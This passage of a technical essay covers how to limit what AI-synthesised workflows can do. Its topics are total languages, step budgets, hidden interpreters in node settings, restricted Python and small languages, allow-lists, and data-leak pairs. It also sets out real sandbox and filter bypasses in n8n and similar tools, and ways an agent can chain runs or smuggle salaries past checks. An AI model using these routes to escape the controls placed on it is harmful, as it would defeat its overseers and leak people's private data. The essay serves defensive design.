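An ordinary program can list every program of at most N characters in a total language, meaning one in which every program halts. Given the number i, it runs the ith program on i and returns a different answer, or returns 0 if i is past the end of the list. It always halts, because every program on the list does. It disagrees with each of them on at least one input, so a program in the total language that computes the same function must be longer than N characters. Such a program exists, because only finitely many inputs have answers other than 0, and a table can store those. The ordinary program might take a few thousand characters, most of them for an interpreter for the total language.

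Nobody needs that function, and the blog post acknowledges that Blum's theorem guarantees only that a bad case exists. However, its explanation of the theorem points to a more ordinary problem, which is that a program in a total language has to include the reason it halts in its code, while a program with unrestricted loops can leave it out. The timer in the divisor program is an example. The extra length slows a synthesiser that searches, since doubling the length of a program roughly squares the number of candidates.

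One way to avoid the extra code is to keep the proof separate. NuPRL, a proof system described in the post, lets the programmer write an ordinary recursive program and supply a termination proof alongside it. A synthesiser could do the same, with a checker that rejects any program whose proof fails. The proof might be long, but it would not slow the program down.

### How much easier checking becomes

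Removing loops makes it easier to determine whether a program for some task exists, but Kim shows that the question remains undecidable. In a language with unrestricted loops, the question is whether there is a program such that, for every input, there is a finished run with an acceptable result. Mathematicians call questions of this form Σ⁰₃, where the 3 counts the alternating "there is" and "for every" clauses. Without loops, every run finishes, so the question becomes whether there is a program whose result is acceptable for every input, which is Σ⁰₂. Kim proves that neither question can be expressed at a lower level. His definition of loop-free covers any language in which a program's result can always be computed, including languages with bounded loops.

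Suppose an oracle could instantly tell whether a given program meets the specification on every input. A synthesiser could then try programs in order of length until it found one that works, but it would search forever if none existed. Removing loops would make the oracle's check much easier, because it would only involve determining whether a bad input exists, not whether the program halts. The synthesiser would still search forever when no program works. A safety designer hopes to learn that a problem has no solution, but even with the oracle, no algorithm can always recognise this.

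The synthesiser itself can also run forever, even when every program it considers is loop-free. In counterexample-guided synthesis, a standard method, it finds a program that handles a few example inputs, looks for an input on which the program fails, adds that input to the examples and tries again. This process never finishes on the earlier task of copying y into x with only constants to test against, because each new program handles all the examples so far and fails on some larger number. Kim notes that a perfect way of finding counterexamples would not help.

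These results describe the worst case over all problems. Meyer and Ritchie warn against reading too much into such results, since algorithms can still handle the cases people care about. MESSY, for example, settled many unrealizable problems.

### Multiplication without loops

Checking even one loop-free program can be impossible in general if the program can multiply integers of any size. Consider a loop-free workflow that takes three whole numbers, positive or negative, from a user, computes x³ + y³ + z³ with Formula, and emails the salary table to an outsider if the result is 42. Whether it can leak the table depends on whether x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians began searching for one in the 1950s. In 2019 Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a solution in which each number has 17 digits, so ordinary testing would have missed the leak.

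No general method can replace such searches. In his tenth problem, posed in 1900, David Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such procedure exists in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. Since a loop-free workflow can test any such equation, no checker can always decide whether a loop-free workflow leaks. This argument doesn't need even the bounded loops used in the version of Rice's theorem for programs that always halt.

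A designer can avoid this problem in several ways. A checker can refuse every workflow that connects the salary table to an outside message, whatever condition guards the connection. The library can allow multiplication only by constants, because complete algorithms exist for whole-number arithmetic with addition and comparison. The company could then add 20 per cent tax, with suitable rounding, but could not multiply a price by a quantity. Or the interpreter can limit the size of numbers.

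With 64-bit numbers, the question becomes decidable because three inputs have a finite number of possible combinations, 2^192. The answer depends on what happens when a number grows too large. If the interpreter stops the workflow, this workflow never leaks, because searches have ruled out solutions small enough to fit. On many computers, numbers instead wrap around to the other end of the range. The workflow then leaks when y is 1, z is 0 and x is a certain 64-bit number whose cube wraps around to 41. A proof is valid only if the checker and the interpreter treat numbers that are too large in the same way.

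### One query for a whole program

Nobody has to try all 2^192 combinations. David, Kroening and Lewis (2015), in *Using Program Synthesis for Program Analysis*, describe a subset of the C language with three restrictions that make complete checking possible:

- Every loop has a constant limit on its repetitions.
- Recursion goes no deeper than a constant.
- Every array has a constant size.

A bounded model checker replaces a loop of up to ten passes with ten copies of its contents. It then turns the program into one large logical formula, with a true-or-false unknown for each binary digit of each variable, and uses a solver to check whether any values make the program break a given rule. In most uses, this finds only errors that occur within a chosen number of passes. Here no loop can exceed its limit, so if no values break the rule, the program follows it for every input.

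David and colleagues give the formula's size as roughly the program's length times the largest loop limit, although nested loops multiply the copies further. Checking one program is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to verify, but the researchers note that solvers handle many practical cases fairly efficiently. The Linux kernel applies similar limits to eBPF programs, small extensions that it checks before running.

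These limits are tighter than LOOP's. A LOOP program can read the number of repetitions from its input, while the model checker needs a constant. A for-each loop over a table therefore qualifies only if the table has a fixed maximum length, such as 1,000 rows.

The method can cover many programs at once. David and colleagues treat the program as an input by writing an interpreter in their restricted C and letting the solver choose the instructions it receives. A designer could use this to check whether any workflow of up to ten nodes leaks on any data within fixed limits. A single query can settle the question, because one workflow and one set of data, or two sets for full secrecy, are enough to show a leak. Finding a program that works on every input is harder. David and colleagues show that, for programs with finitely many states, this problem is complete for NEXPTIME, a class provably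 larger than NP.

### Halting and finishing soon

A proof that a program halts puts no useful limit on how long it takes. Add a doubling instruction to LOOP and consider this program:

```
X = 1
LOOP N
  Y = 1
  LOOP X
    Y = 2 × Y
  END
  X = Y
END
```

The inner loop doubles Y once for each unit of X, so each pass of the outer loop replaces x with 2^x.

| N | Final value of X | Doublings in the last pass |
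|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 16 |
| 5 | 2^65536 | 65,536 |
| 6 | 2 to the power 2^65536 | 2^65536 |

The program halts for both N = 5 and N = 6, by the same proof. For N = 5 it performs 65,559 doublings, which a laptop can finish in moments, and the result, 2^65536, has 19,729 digits. For N = 6 it needs another 2^65536 doublings. If a machine had performed a billion billion doublings every second since the Big Bang, the number completed so far would have only 36 digits.

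The program computes f₃ from Meyer and Ritchie's series. Meyer and Ritchie remark that a program whose running time truly needs f₇ might as well contain an infinite loop, since for any input above 2 it would run for longer than the Milky Way will exist.

### Setting a step budget

The usual protection is a step budget, a limit on steps, time or memory after which the interpreter stops the program. RepeatUntil with a step budget is in effect a loop bounded by the interpreter. Turner describes the same device inside a total language and calls it a "sledge-hammer approach". The programmer gives a function an extra numeric argument, initially an upper limit on the work required, and lowers it with every call. Any algorithm with a computable limit on its running time can be written this way.

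The budget should count work, such as rows processed, rather than nodes run. The third Join in the earlier example counts as one node but would produce 10^24 rows. Counting work is also more predictable than counting seconds, because a workflow that finishes in time when the system is quiet might fail when it is busy. Memory needs its own limit, since doubling a huge number a few times can use a lot of it.

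Past runs are a reasonable guide to how large the budget should be. If the heaviest legitimate workflow processes two million rows at the end of the month, a budget of ten million leaves room for growth. The exact figure matters little when runaway work is much larger than normal work. In the 2^x program, any budget from 65,559 doublings up to a number with 19,729 digits allows N = 5 and stops N = 6. But a slow but useful workflow can look exactly like a runaway one, and then someone has to decide whether to let it continue.

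The model that writes the workflow also must not be able to raise the budget, so the budget can't be one of a node's settings. The budget should cover everything a request starts. If each workflow can start two others, each with its own full budget, ten rounds produce more than 1,000 workflows.

Stopping a workflow abruptly can leave its work half done. Suppose a for-each sends reminders to 200 employees and the budget runs out after 120. Restarting the workflow sends those 120 people a second reminder, but not restarting it leaves 80 without one. The interpreter can avoid this by holding all messages until the workflow has finished. A database transaction similarly applies either all of a set of changes or none. Neither method works for an HttpRequest whose reply the workflow needs before it can continue. For such requests, the interpreter has to record which ones it has completed so that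 a second run can skip them.

Cleanly stopping a workflow that has run out of budget can still leak information. If the workflow loops endlessly only when a certain salary is above 100,000, an outsider who learns that it was stopped also learns about the salary.

### Loops without a loop node

A library with no loop node can still allow endless repetition, for example through functions passed as values. Suppose a package can hold a function that accepts packages. Let "apply" be the function that opens a package, takes out the function inside and runs it on that same package. If package p contains "apply", running "apply" on p opens p, finds "apply" and runs it on p again, and so on forever. This happens even though no function calls itself by name and the program contains no loop instruction. Turner's language prevents it by banning any data type that contains a function taking that same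 type as its input.

In a node system, the equivalent is a node that receives a workflow through a wire and runs it. A for-each node avoids the problem if its contents are fixed when the workflow is written. Turner's ban is narrower, so his language can keep functions as values while every program still halts.

Some tools are Turing-complete even though their designers intended them for a much narrower job. The standard Unix command *find* searches a folder and everything inside it, and can run a command on each file it finds. *Turing Completeness of GNU find* (2026) proves that *find*, combined with the folder-creating command *mkdir*, can compute anything a computer can. The proof imitates a 2-tag system, a simple machine that reads the first symbol of a string, deletes the first two symbols, appends a fixed string that depends on the symbol it read, and repeats. The names of nested folders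 hold the string, and *find*'s pattern matching copies the part to keep into the name of a new folder. As with a for-each loop over a list that grows during the loop, the danger is that the search may never end.

The paper shows that removing *mkdir* alone leaves *find* Turing-complete, because *find* can still read and write files as it runs. It uses those files to imitate a two-counter machine, which has two numbers that it can raise by one, lower by one and compare with zero. Removing only back-references, the pattern-matching feature that copies text in the first proof, also leaves *find* Turing-complete.

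*Expressivity of AuDaLa* (2024) proves that AuDaLa, a language for programs that do many things at once, is Turing-complete despite its simple, rigid design. It is therefore no less complex than general-purpose languages, so a simple design is poor evidence that a language's programs are easy to analyse completely.

Workflows that start each other can create the same power from ordinary nodes. Suppose an arriving message can start a workflow, which receives the message's contents as a table. A workflow could then read two numbers and a label from the message, use Filter to pick out the case that applies, use Formula to raise or lower a number, and use SendMessage to mail the new numbers and label to its own address. The sequence of runs can stop if SendMessage sends nothing when the table is empty. Each run is short and has no loop, but the sequence is a two-counter machine, which can carry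 out any computation if its numbers can grow without limit.

More often the loop will be an accident, such as two workflows that each answer the other's messages. The platform could catch such loops by forbidding cycles in a graph of which workflows can start which, but the graph may not be known in advance because a workflow can compute the address it writes to. A cautious checker has to assume that it can write to any address. Alternatively, every message can carry a count of the runs that led to it, and the platform can refuse to start another run once the count passes a limit. The count has to be stored where a workflow cannot reset it.

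An AI agent that uses the synthesiser creates the same kind of loop from outside when it requests a workflow, runs it and uses the result to request another. The agent may never halt even if every workflow does, and it can carry information from one run to the next in its own notes. This can be deliberate, since a service that should run indefinitely can consist of runs that each halt. Turner allows for such services with a separate kind of data that may be infinite, so that an operating system can turn an endless stream of requests into an endless stream of responses, provided that each response takes finite time.

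An outer loop weakens some guarantees more than others. If no single workflow can change a stored table, a million workflows in a row cannot change one either. But a limit of one message per workflow allows a million messages in a million runs. The secrecy of salaries can also fail, because the agent may copy salaries that one workflow returned into the settings of the next.

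## Withholding nodes that run code or act on the outside world

The proof that no workflow changes a stored table covered only the eight ordinary nodes. It fails once the library includes RunCode, and so does any guarantee that workflows halt. RunCode's settings can hold a program that does anything the interpreter's own process may do on its host machine, including opening the files it can open, reaching the addresses it can reach and using the passwords it holds. Every library with an unrestricted RunCode therefore allows the same effects, whichever other nodes the designer removes. If the designer removes SendMessage, for instance, the model can still send mail by writing a few lines of code.

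n8n has run into this problem with Execute Command, its node for running commands on the host. Administrators can stop workflows from reading environment variables, which are settings of the host process and often include passwords. In *How N8N_BLOCK_ENV_ACCESS_IN_NODE should work?*, a forum thread started by a user called M600, a reply from n8n explained that this setting does not limit shell commands, so an administrator has to block Execute Command as well. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/N8n package* includes a similar case from 2025. The node that reads and writes files kept to permitted folders but overlooked symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. Someone with Execute Command could create such a link and get past the limit.

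Execute Command became the subject of a security advisory on October 9, 2025, according to GitLab's *GHSA-365g-vjw2-grx8* (2025). The advisory in Docker Scout's *GHSA-365g-vjw2-grx8* gives a severity of 8.8 out of 10. The node was working as intended, so the remedy was to disable it rather than fix the code. Two months later, n8n disabled it by default, along with a node that starts workflows when local files change, according to its *v2.0 Breaking changes*.

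That advisory was about people who can build workflows but whom the company does not fully trust. A program synthesiser is in the same position, since it also builds workflows. Exploiting most of the n8n flaws described below also required permission to create or edit workflows, which limits the danger from outsiders but not from a synthesiser.

A designer who needs RunCode can shrink H by running the code on a separate machine with few permissions. The rest of the library still matters in that case, because the code cannot do everything the interpreter can.

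### Kinds of node to question

RunCode is the clearest case, but other nodes can give a workflow similar powers.

| Kind | Example | Reason to question it |
|---|---|---|
| Code and shell commands | RunCode | Its settings can hold any program |
| Imports and reflection | A code node that can load modules or look up its own parts by name | Programs can reach functions that nobody put in the library |
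| Files | A node that reads or writes any path | Reading can expose passwords, and writing can change what other software does |
| Network | HttpRequest | Data can leave, and requests come from inside the company's network |
| New workflows | A node that runs a workflow supplied as text | A checker may never examine the new workflow |
| Another language model | A node that sends a prompt and returns the reply | The model's operator receives the data, and later nodes may act on an unpredictable reply |

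A node that writes files can also let users run code. OSV's *GHSA-x2mw-7j39-93xq* (2026) describes how n8n users could do this by combining the file-writing node with Git, a program that tracks versions of files. Git can run commands listed in its configuration, so a user who could change that configuration and then start a Git operation could run commands on the host. By default, n8n's file nodes now work only inside one folder.

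Nodes that start workflows need checks that cover the contents of those workflows. One n8n node accepts a complete inner workflow as text in its settings. GitLab records that n8n checked whether users could use the credentials named in the outer workflow, but not those named in the inner one, so a user could use someone else's credentials. n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes* says that version 3.0, which is in early access, removes the options to load an inner workflow from a web address or a local file. A workflow loaded in either way could change after someone had checked it.

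A language-model node in a synthesised workflow can act as a second synthesiser. n8n's AI Transform node, also removed in version 3.0, used model-generated JavaScript. Agents that can call tools pose the same problem. In n8n, a workflow's owner could restrict which other workflows could call it, but GitLab notes that the restriction did not apply when an agent called the workflow as a tool. Even a model with no tools can cause trouble if its reply is used as the address in SendMessage, because the text it read may have influenced that reply.

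### Interpreters inside ordinary nodes

Removing every node with an obvious code setting may still leave a way to run code. Many ordinary settings contain text in a small language, such as a message template, a database query, a formula or a search pattern. The node needs an interpreter for that language, and programmers often reuse one that can do far more than the node needs.

n8n's Merge node does the same job as Join in the office library. One of its modes accepts a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. On February 4, 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25056* (2026) reported that users could write files on the server through this mode, which might let them run code. NVD's *CVE-2026-27497 Detail*, published three weeks later, describes flaws that did let them run code. In March, OSV's *GHSA-58qr-rcgv-642v* (2026) reported more, because the query engine's restrictions still did not cover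 certain SQL statements. The mode appeared again in April, in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *n8n security advisory (AV26-379)* (2026). The February and March notices advised administrators who could not install the fixes immediately to disable Merge or restrict who could edit workflows. A designer sorting nodes by name would probably have called Merge harmless.

n8n also lets users put expressions in ordinary settings, where a piece of JavaScript computes the value. A filter is supposed to keep these expressions from reaching the host. After a critical flaw in 2025, GitLab's list shows five more ways around the protections in 2026. Two entries from July 22, GitLab's *GHSA-gv7g-jm28-cr3m* (2026) and GitLab's *CVE-2026-65591* (2026), add a sixth and a seventh. Some of the flaws involved JavaScript syntax that the filter handled wrongly. In another, an expression could replace a built-in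 function that the expression engine itself relied on. n8n issued patches, and Corgea's *n8n* gives switching to a newer expression engine as a temporary measure for one of the July flaws. Blocking nodes by name does not solve this problem, because the expressions are in the settings of nodes that remain.

The text that reaches an interpreter can come from someone other than the workflow's author. According to OSV's *GHSA-75g8-rv7v-32f7* (2026), certain n8n forms evaluated visitors' input as expressions, so someone without an account could supply code. In a related flaw, n8n's Send Email node did not check that the parts of a message were text, and the underlying mail software could treat other kinds of value as a file to read or a web address to fetch.

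A search pattern can cause harm even if it runs no code. GitLab describes a pattern in n8n that took so long to match against certain file paths that one workflow could freeze the platform for everyone. The fix replaced it with a pattern whose matching time grows in proportion to the length of the path.

The interpreter can also be on someone else's computer. *LLMs Need a Smaller Executable World* gives the example of GitHub, a service that stores code and offers outside programs a fixed set of operations. One of those operations starts a GitHub workflow, which can run shell commands. HttpRequest is broader, because it can send a program to any online service that runs code and collect the result. A library with HttpRequest can therefore compute anything computable even without RunCode and RepeatUntil, although the remote program has only the remote machine's permissions and whatever data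 the workflow sent.

### Checking the office library's text settings

A designer can look for hidden interpreters by taking each text setting in turn:

1. Find every piece of software that reads the text, including code libraries the node uses and outside services it contacts.
2. Look up everything that software accepts. The node's documentation may show only simple examples.
3. Check whether the text can come from a table or an incoming message while the workflow runs.
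4. Replace free text with a choice from a list, a number or separate fields wherever possible.
5. Test any free text that remains. Enter a harmless sum in the notation of each language found in step 2. If the answer comes out instead of the sum, something has evaluated the text.

Step 5 can reveal an interpreter but cannot prove that there isn't one, so it does not replace reading the node's implementation. For the office library, the results might look like this:

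| Node | Text setting | What might interpret it | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReadTable | Table name | The database, if the node pastes the name into a query | A choice from a list of tables |
| Filter, RepeatUntil | Condition | A general expression evaluator | Separate fields for column, comparison and value |
| Sort, Join, Sum | Column name | The database | A choice from the table's columns |
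| Formula | Arithmetic | The language in which the node is written | A parser that accepts only numbers, column names and four operations |
| DraftMessage | Message text | A template engine | Plain text with named gaps, each filled once |
| SendMessage | Address | The mail software | A choice from the company directory |
| CallWorkflow | Workflow name | The interpreter itself | A choice from a list of reviewed workflows |
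| HttpRequest | Address and contents | Any service on the web | None |
| RunCode | Code | The host machine | None |

Even inputs as simple as table and column names can be unsafe. n8n's nodes for three common databases let the database read specially written names as part of a query. GitLab notes that the fix missed two other database nodes, which had to be fixed separately. A designer who finds a hidden interpreter in one node should therefore look for the same interpreter in every other node.

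DraftMessage should fill all the gaps in a template in a single pass, because the inserted text might itself contain the notation for a gap. If a customer's name contains that notation and the node processes the finished message again, it will treat the customer's text as part of the program.

A condition split into fields is still written in a language. Traid's *We made the AI write in a language it can't break out*, which describes a platform for small web apps, makes this point about apps stored as structured data. Any condition must be either a string that something evaluates or a special element meaning "compare these two things", and both are languages. But the designer can choose everything that the second one can express.

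### Cutting down Python

Companies that want more flexibility than fixed nodes provide can keep a code node but accept only part of an existing language. The open-source tool lackpy uses a language model to write a short Python program, then checks and runs it. The program can call a chosen set of tools, which serve as the node library. lackpy's *Language Spec* lists what the checker rejects and why.

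| Rejected | lackpy's reason |
|---|---|
| import | It gives access to arbitrary modules |
| def, lambda | New functions escape control over which names a program can use |
| class | Python's object system bypasses the same control |
| while | The loop has no bound |
| try and except | Hiding errors can hide violations |
| global, nonlocal | They let code reach outside its own scope |
| del | It changes which names exist |
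| assert | It behaves differently when Python runs in optimised mode |
| open | Programs should use files only through the supplied tools, which lackpy can trace |
| getattr, setattr and similar functions | They allow reflection |
| map, filter, reduce | They make a program harder to trace |

Python turns a program's text into a tree in which each loop, function call or other construct is a separate item. lackpy checks this tree against a list of permitted constructs. Checking the tree rather than the text lets it distinguish an actual import from the word "import" in a message. The program also runs with only 23 of Python's built-in functions, so a forbidden built-in is unavailable even if the checker misses a call to it.

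Reflection is hard to remove from Python because every value has links to other parts of the language. A program can start from a string, look up its type and continue from there towards the interpreter's internals. Python marks many of these links with double underscores, so lackpy also rejects any string constant that contains two underscores in a row.

The specification leaves one large gap because lackpy checks direct function calls against its lists but not method calls, which are operations attached to a value. A program can do little harm with the methods of a list of invoices, but if a tool returns an open database connection, the program may be able to use every operation the connection offers, including deletion. The designer therefore has to check what each tool returns as well as what it does.

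Method calls also weaken the ban on unbounded loops. The published rules appear to allow a for loop over a list that grows on each pass, which in Python continues until memory runs out. lackpy users can add their own rules, including one described in lackpy's *Custom Validation Rules* that forbids for loops. Added rules can only tighten the built-in checks, so a mistake in one cannot permit anything that lackpy normally rejects.

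n8n's experience shows how often this approach can fail. Version 2.0 replaced its Python node, which used a form of Python called Pyodide that runs inside JavaScript programs, partly to improve security. The new node used ordinary Python in a separate process, with a checker. GCVE records that users could still break out of it before version 2.4.8. GitLab lists two later flaws, one that bypassed the checker and another that let users run arbitrary code in the container where the node ran.

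Other products have had similar trouble. *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* (Tokarev and Pearl, 2026) reports that one architectural flaw exposed seven products, and that teams using Pyodide commonly rely on blocking certain imports. These failures show that a designer who restricts Python has to understand a great deal of the language that the synthesiser will never need, though they do not prove that every restricted Python is unsafe.

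### Building a small language instead

The alternative is to start with nothing and add each operation deliberately. *Why I Don't Want an LLM Generating Java Business Logic* (Verhas, 2026) presents BUBAS, a language for business rules. A BUBAS program for approving orders can load an order, calculate its total, compare the total with a limit, then approve or reject the order. If a model writes DELETE_ALL_ORDERS, the program does not compile, because that name is undefined. Verhas also hopes that the manager responsible for a rule, who cannot read Java, will be able to review the program.

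The interpreter for such a language doesn't need access to the host's programming language. Traid's platform uses a small language based on Clojure, a general-purpose language whose syntax models can already write. Programs can communicate with the platform only through functions that Traid has registered. The interpreter was built without file or network operations, so Traid doesn't have to block them.

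Verhas writes that "The boundary bounds naming, not doing", meaning that it limits which functions a program can call but not what those functions do. If a designer added a function called RUN_SHELL_COMMAND, the small language would allow everything the designer had hoped to exclude. BUBAS programs can also loop forever, since Verhas has not yet added a step limit.

A new language takes more work to create. In *LLMs Need a Smaller Executable World*, Verhas describes considering one for controlling a telescope, with operations for pointing, focusing and taking pictures. Adding loops and branches began to look like reinventing a general-purpose language, so Verhas chose restricted Python instead. Verhas argues that language models have since made the parser, checks and examples much easier to write. Someone still has to decide which operations the work requires, and Verhas warns that some teams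 will find nobody can list them.

Models also need to learn what the language lacks. Traid found that its model kept trying to use features of ordinary Clojure, such as exception handling. When told that a feature was unsupported, the model wrote the same thing again. Error messages that named the correct alternative worked better, and a working example helped more than a paragraph of instructions.

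Pydantic, a company that makes software for Python programmers, offers a compromise called Monty. Models can write familiar Python syntax, but their programs have no built-in way to reach the host, including its files, environment variables and network. Any tools the designer supplies still need the same scrutiny as functions in a new language.

| | Restricted Python | A new small language |
|---|---|---|
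| Starting point | Everything Python can do | Nothing |
| A forgotten feature | May leave a way out | Makes some useful programs impossible |
| The model's familiarity | High | Low, unless the syntax resembles a known language |
| Main work | Finding every unwanted route | Choosing and building every operation |
| Remaining danger | The supplied tools and gaps in the checker | The supplied functions and bugs in the interpreter |

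A new language is usually better than a restricted version of an existing one when a synthesiser needs only a few dozen known operations. Users complain if the new language lacks an operation they need, but a missing restriction on an existing language may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

### Allow-lists and deny-lists

n8n can restrict nodes with an allow-list, which permits only the nodes it names, or a deny-list, which permits all nodes except those it names. According to n8n's *Nodes*, the allow-list is empty by default, and the deny-list starts with the two nodes that version 2.0 disabled. Administrators can also block nodes for individual projects, but n8n recommends the deny-list for nodes that must never run.

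n8n suggests that administrators first consider blocking Execute Command and the node that reads and writes files. An administrator who blocked only those two in early 2026 would still have left Merge, the Python node and the expression engine available, all of which had serious flaws that year. A deny-list also needs to be reviewed with every update, because any new node is available until someone blocks it, whereas an allow-list keeps new nodes unavailable until someone approves them.

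Even specialists leave gaps in deny-lists. n8n has an optional list of network addresses that workflows may not contact, intended to protect a company's internal machines. Version 3.0 adds four ranges to the list. Two of them contain IPv6 addresses that can represent IPv4 addresses, so workflows might previously have been able to reach a blocked machine through an IPv6 address that was not on the list.

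Allow-lists can fail through careless matching. GitLab describes an n8n setting that was supposed to accept requests only from listed network addresses. It checked whether the sender's address contained a listed one, so an entry for 10.0.0.1 would also have admitted 10.0.0.12. An allow-list also cannot help when a permitted node does too much, as with Merge, which most companies would have allowed.

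A deny-list can be a useful second layer. Fortinet, a security company, changed one product to accept only approved Python modules after finding that programs could import others indirectly. It also permanently banned some high-risk modules, including those for network connections and for loading stored Python objects. The ban protects customers who might otherwise approve one without realising what it can do.

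The designer should also check how the system treats an empty list. Langflow, another tool for building AI workflows, has a list of approved model providers and a list of blocked components, such as its node for running Python. If the list of approved providers is empty, Langflow permits every provider. Someone who cleared that list in an emergency to shut off all providers would instead allow them all.

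### Replacing broad nodes with narrow ones

Removing a dangerous node can also remove a function people need every day, but the designer can often replace it with a node that performs only that function. If staff mostly use RunCode to calculate discounts, Formula can do that instead. If half of them use HttpRequest to get exchange rates, the library can offer an ExchangeRate node that contacts one service at a fixed address.

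Formula is safe only if it has its own small parser, because passing its text to the host language would let it run arbitrary code, as RunCode does. Even with its own parser, Formula can use up memory. A chain of twenty Formula nodes that starts with 10 and squares the result at each node produces a number with 1,048,577 digits, so the interpreter must limit the size of numbers. Formula can also disguise data. If a workflow adds an invoice total to a salary and sends out the sum, a filter looking for salary figures will not recognise it.

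ExchangeRate still sends something to an outside service, because each request includes the name of a currency. If the currency setting accepts any text, a workflow can put a salary there. If it offers only 30 currencies, a workflow can still encode the salary in a sequence of lookups. Five lookups have 30^5 = 24.3 million possible sequences, enough to represent any whole-number salary below a million. Whoever runs the service could read the salary from the order of the requests if they knew the encoding.

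To prevent this, the platform can download all 30 rates once a day and let ExchangeRate read the stored copy. The outside service then receives the same request every day, whatever the company's data and workflows contain. The platform should refuse redirects to other addresses and accept only numbers as rates. The company still has to trust the service to give correct rates, since a wrong one would change every invoice that uses it.

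A node for one service may allow more than it appears to. n8n's nodes for Elasticsearch, a system for storing and searching documents, built each web address by inserting a document's identifier into it. According to GitLab, an identifier containing certain punctuation could turn a request for one document into a request to another collection or to an administrative function, and that request would carry the company's stored credentials. The fixed nodes treat the whole identifier as a single part of the address and reject values that would still change the destination.

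Restrictions are more reliable when every node has to use the same code to reach the outside world. n8n lets administrators limit the web domains to which a stored credential can be sent. It enforced this limit in the HTTP Request node, but not in the GraphQL node, which sends queries to web services, or in several AI nodes. Even after n8n added the check to its OpenAI node, the menu that listed available models could still send the credential to a domain that wasn't allowed. The latest fix sends all OpenAI requests through one shared check. n8n's limit on file access had the same weakness, since the Git node and an old version of the node for starting workflows could read files outside the permitted folder.

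A node that calls a language model can also have a narrower version. To sort the office's incoming email, a ClassifyEmail node could return one of five labels, such as "invoice" or "complaint", rather than free text. It would treat any other reply from the model as an error, so its output could not contain an address or code. The model's operator would still receive every email, and a sender could word an email to get a particular label. Such manipulation matters little if the label only chooses a folder, but it matters a lot if the "invoice" label starts a payment.

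## Choosing and maintaining the nodes that remain

An office library without its contested nodes still contains ReadTable and SendMessage, which a workflow can combine to leak the salary table. How easily it can do this depends on how much each node does, which settings each node exposes, which types each node accepts, and how many nodes a workflow may contain.

### How much each node should do

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes an AI agent that compiles a bibliography in which every entry must come from DBLP, a public database of research papers. If one tool fetches entries and another appends text to the file, the agent can invent an entry and append it. A larger tool that fetches an entry and writes it to the file in one step prevents this, because the agent never supplies the text. But the agent then can't run code on the entries before the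 tool writes them, so to add only the earliest paper on a subject, the model has to read through the entries itself.

The office faces the same choice. A single node, SendOverdueTotal, could read the invoices, add up the overdue ones and mail the total to the finance manager. A reviewer could check it once, and the model would have no settings to get wrong. But it couldn't give the overdue total for each customer. The five small nodes can handle that request and many others, but nobody has reviewed all the ways to combine them.

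Larger nodes also make programs shorter and therefore easier to find. Reich and Lasowski estimated the number of possible programs in Substance Designer, which is used to make surface textures. Basic materials might need programs of 40 nodes, chosen from 50 kinds, which gives 50^40 (about 10^68) possibilities. For nearly all common materials, they assumed programs of 100 nodes, chosen from 300 kinds plus another 300 that represent changes to settings, which gives 600^100 (about 10^278).

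A sensible compromise is to use large nodes where a workflow accesses private data or interacts with the outside world, and small ones for the computation in between. Filter, Sort and Sum have no side effects, so an unexpected arrangement of them can only produce an unexpected result, and the danger depends on where the workflow sends it.

### Settings, types and length

Suppose ReadTable can read 30 tables, two of them private, and SendMessage can send to 200 colleagues. Even with a fixed message template, the sequence ReadTable, DraftMessage, SendMessage then has 6,000 versions, 400 of which send private data to someone. Moving the two private tables to a separate ReadPayroll node would let the designer apply stricter rules to those 400 versions without affecting the rest.

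Types limit which nodes can connect, so they can also enforce a safety rule. In Zhou and colleagues' preferred solution to the bibliography problem, the fetching function returns each entry in a wrapper called Trusted, which only the library's own code can create. The appending function accepts only Trusted entries. The agent can sort and filter the entries with any code, but it cannot forge one. This design combines the flexibility of small tools with the guarantee of the large one. The office could do the same with addresses by letting only a directory lookup create a value of type Address and making SendMessage reject ordinary text as a recipient.

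Limiting the number of nodes in a workflow makes it easier to read and check, but does not separate harmful workflows from useful ones. Computing the overdue total takes five nodes, while mailing out the whole salary table takes three.

### Listing the pairs that can leak

A designer can find dangerous pairs by checking whether each node, under any setting, can bring in private data and whether it can send data out. In the full twelve-node library, ReadTable, HttpRequest, RunCode and CallWorkflow can bring private data in. HttpRequest can do this by querying other machines on the company's network. SendMessage, HttpRequest, RunCode and CallWorkflow can send data out. That makes 16 dangerous pairs, including nodes paired with themselves.

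| Source of private data | SendMessage | HttpRequest | RunCode | CallWorkflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReadTable | Mails the table | Posts the table to a website | Uploads the table | Hands the table to a workflow that sends it |
| HttpRequest | Mails a reply from an internal machine | Posts the reply elsewhere | Uploads the reply | Hands the reply to a workflow that sends it |
| RunCode | Mails a file that the code read | Posts the file | Reads and uploads the file by itself | Hands the file to a workflow that sends it |
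| CallWorkflow | Mails another workflow's result | Posts the result | Uploads the result | Passes the result from one workflow to another |

Removing the contested nodes leaves one risky combination, ReadTable with SendMessage. The two don't have to be adjacent, since a salary can pass through Join, Formula and DraftMessage between them. The salary doesn't have to appear in the message either. If SendMessage sends nothing when its input is empty, a workflow can keep only salaries above 100,000, replace each remaining row with the word "hello", and send the result. An outsider who receives the message learns that someone earns more than 100,000.

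### Marking private data

One remedy is to give private data its own type. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao et al., 2026) presents TACIT, a system in which agents act by writing Scala programs. Private files arrive in a Classified container. A program can transform the contents only with functions that have no side effects, and the result stays in a Classified container. If the agent prints the container, the agent sees asterisks and the user sees the contents on a separate channel. An agent that needs a summary of a private document can have a trusted local model write one, and the summary is also Classified.

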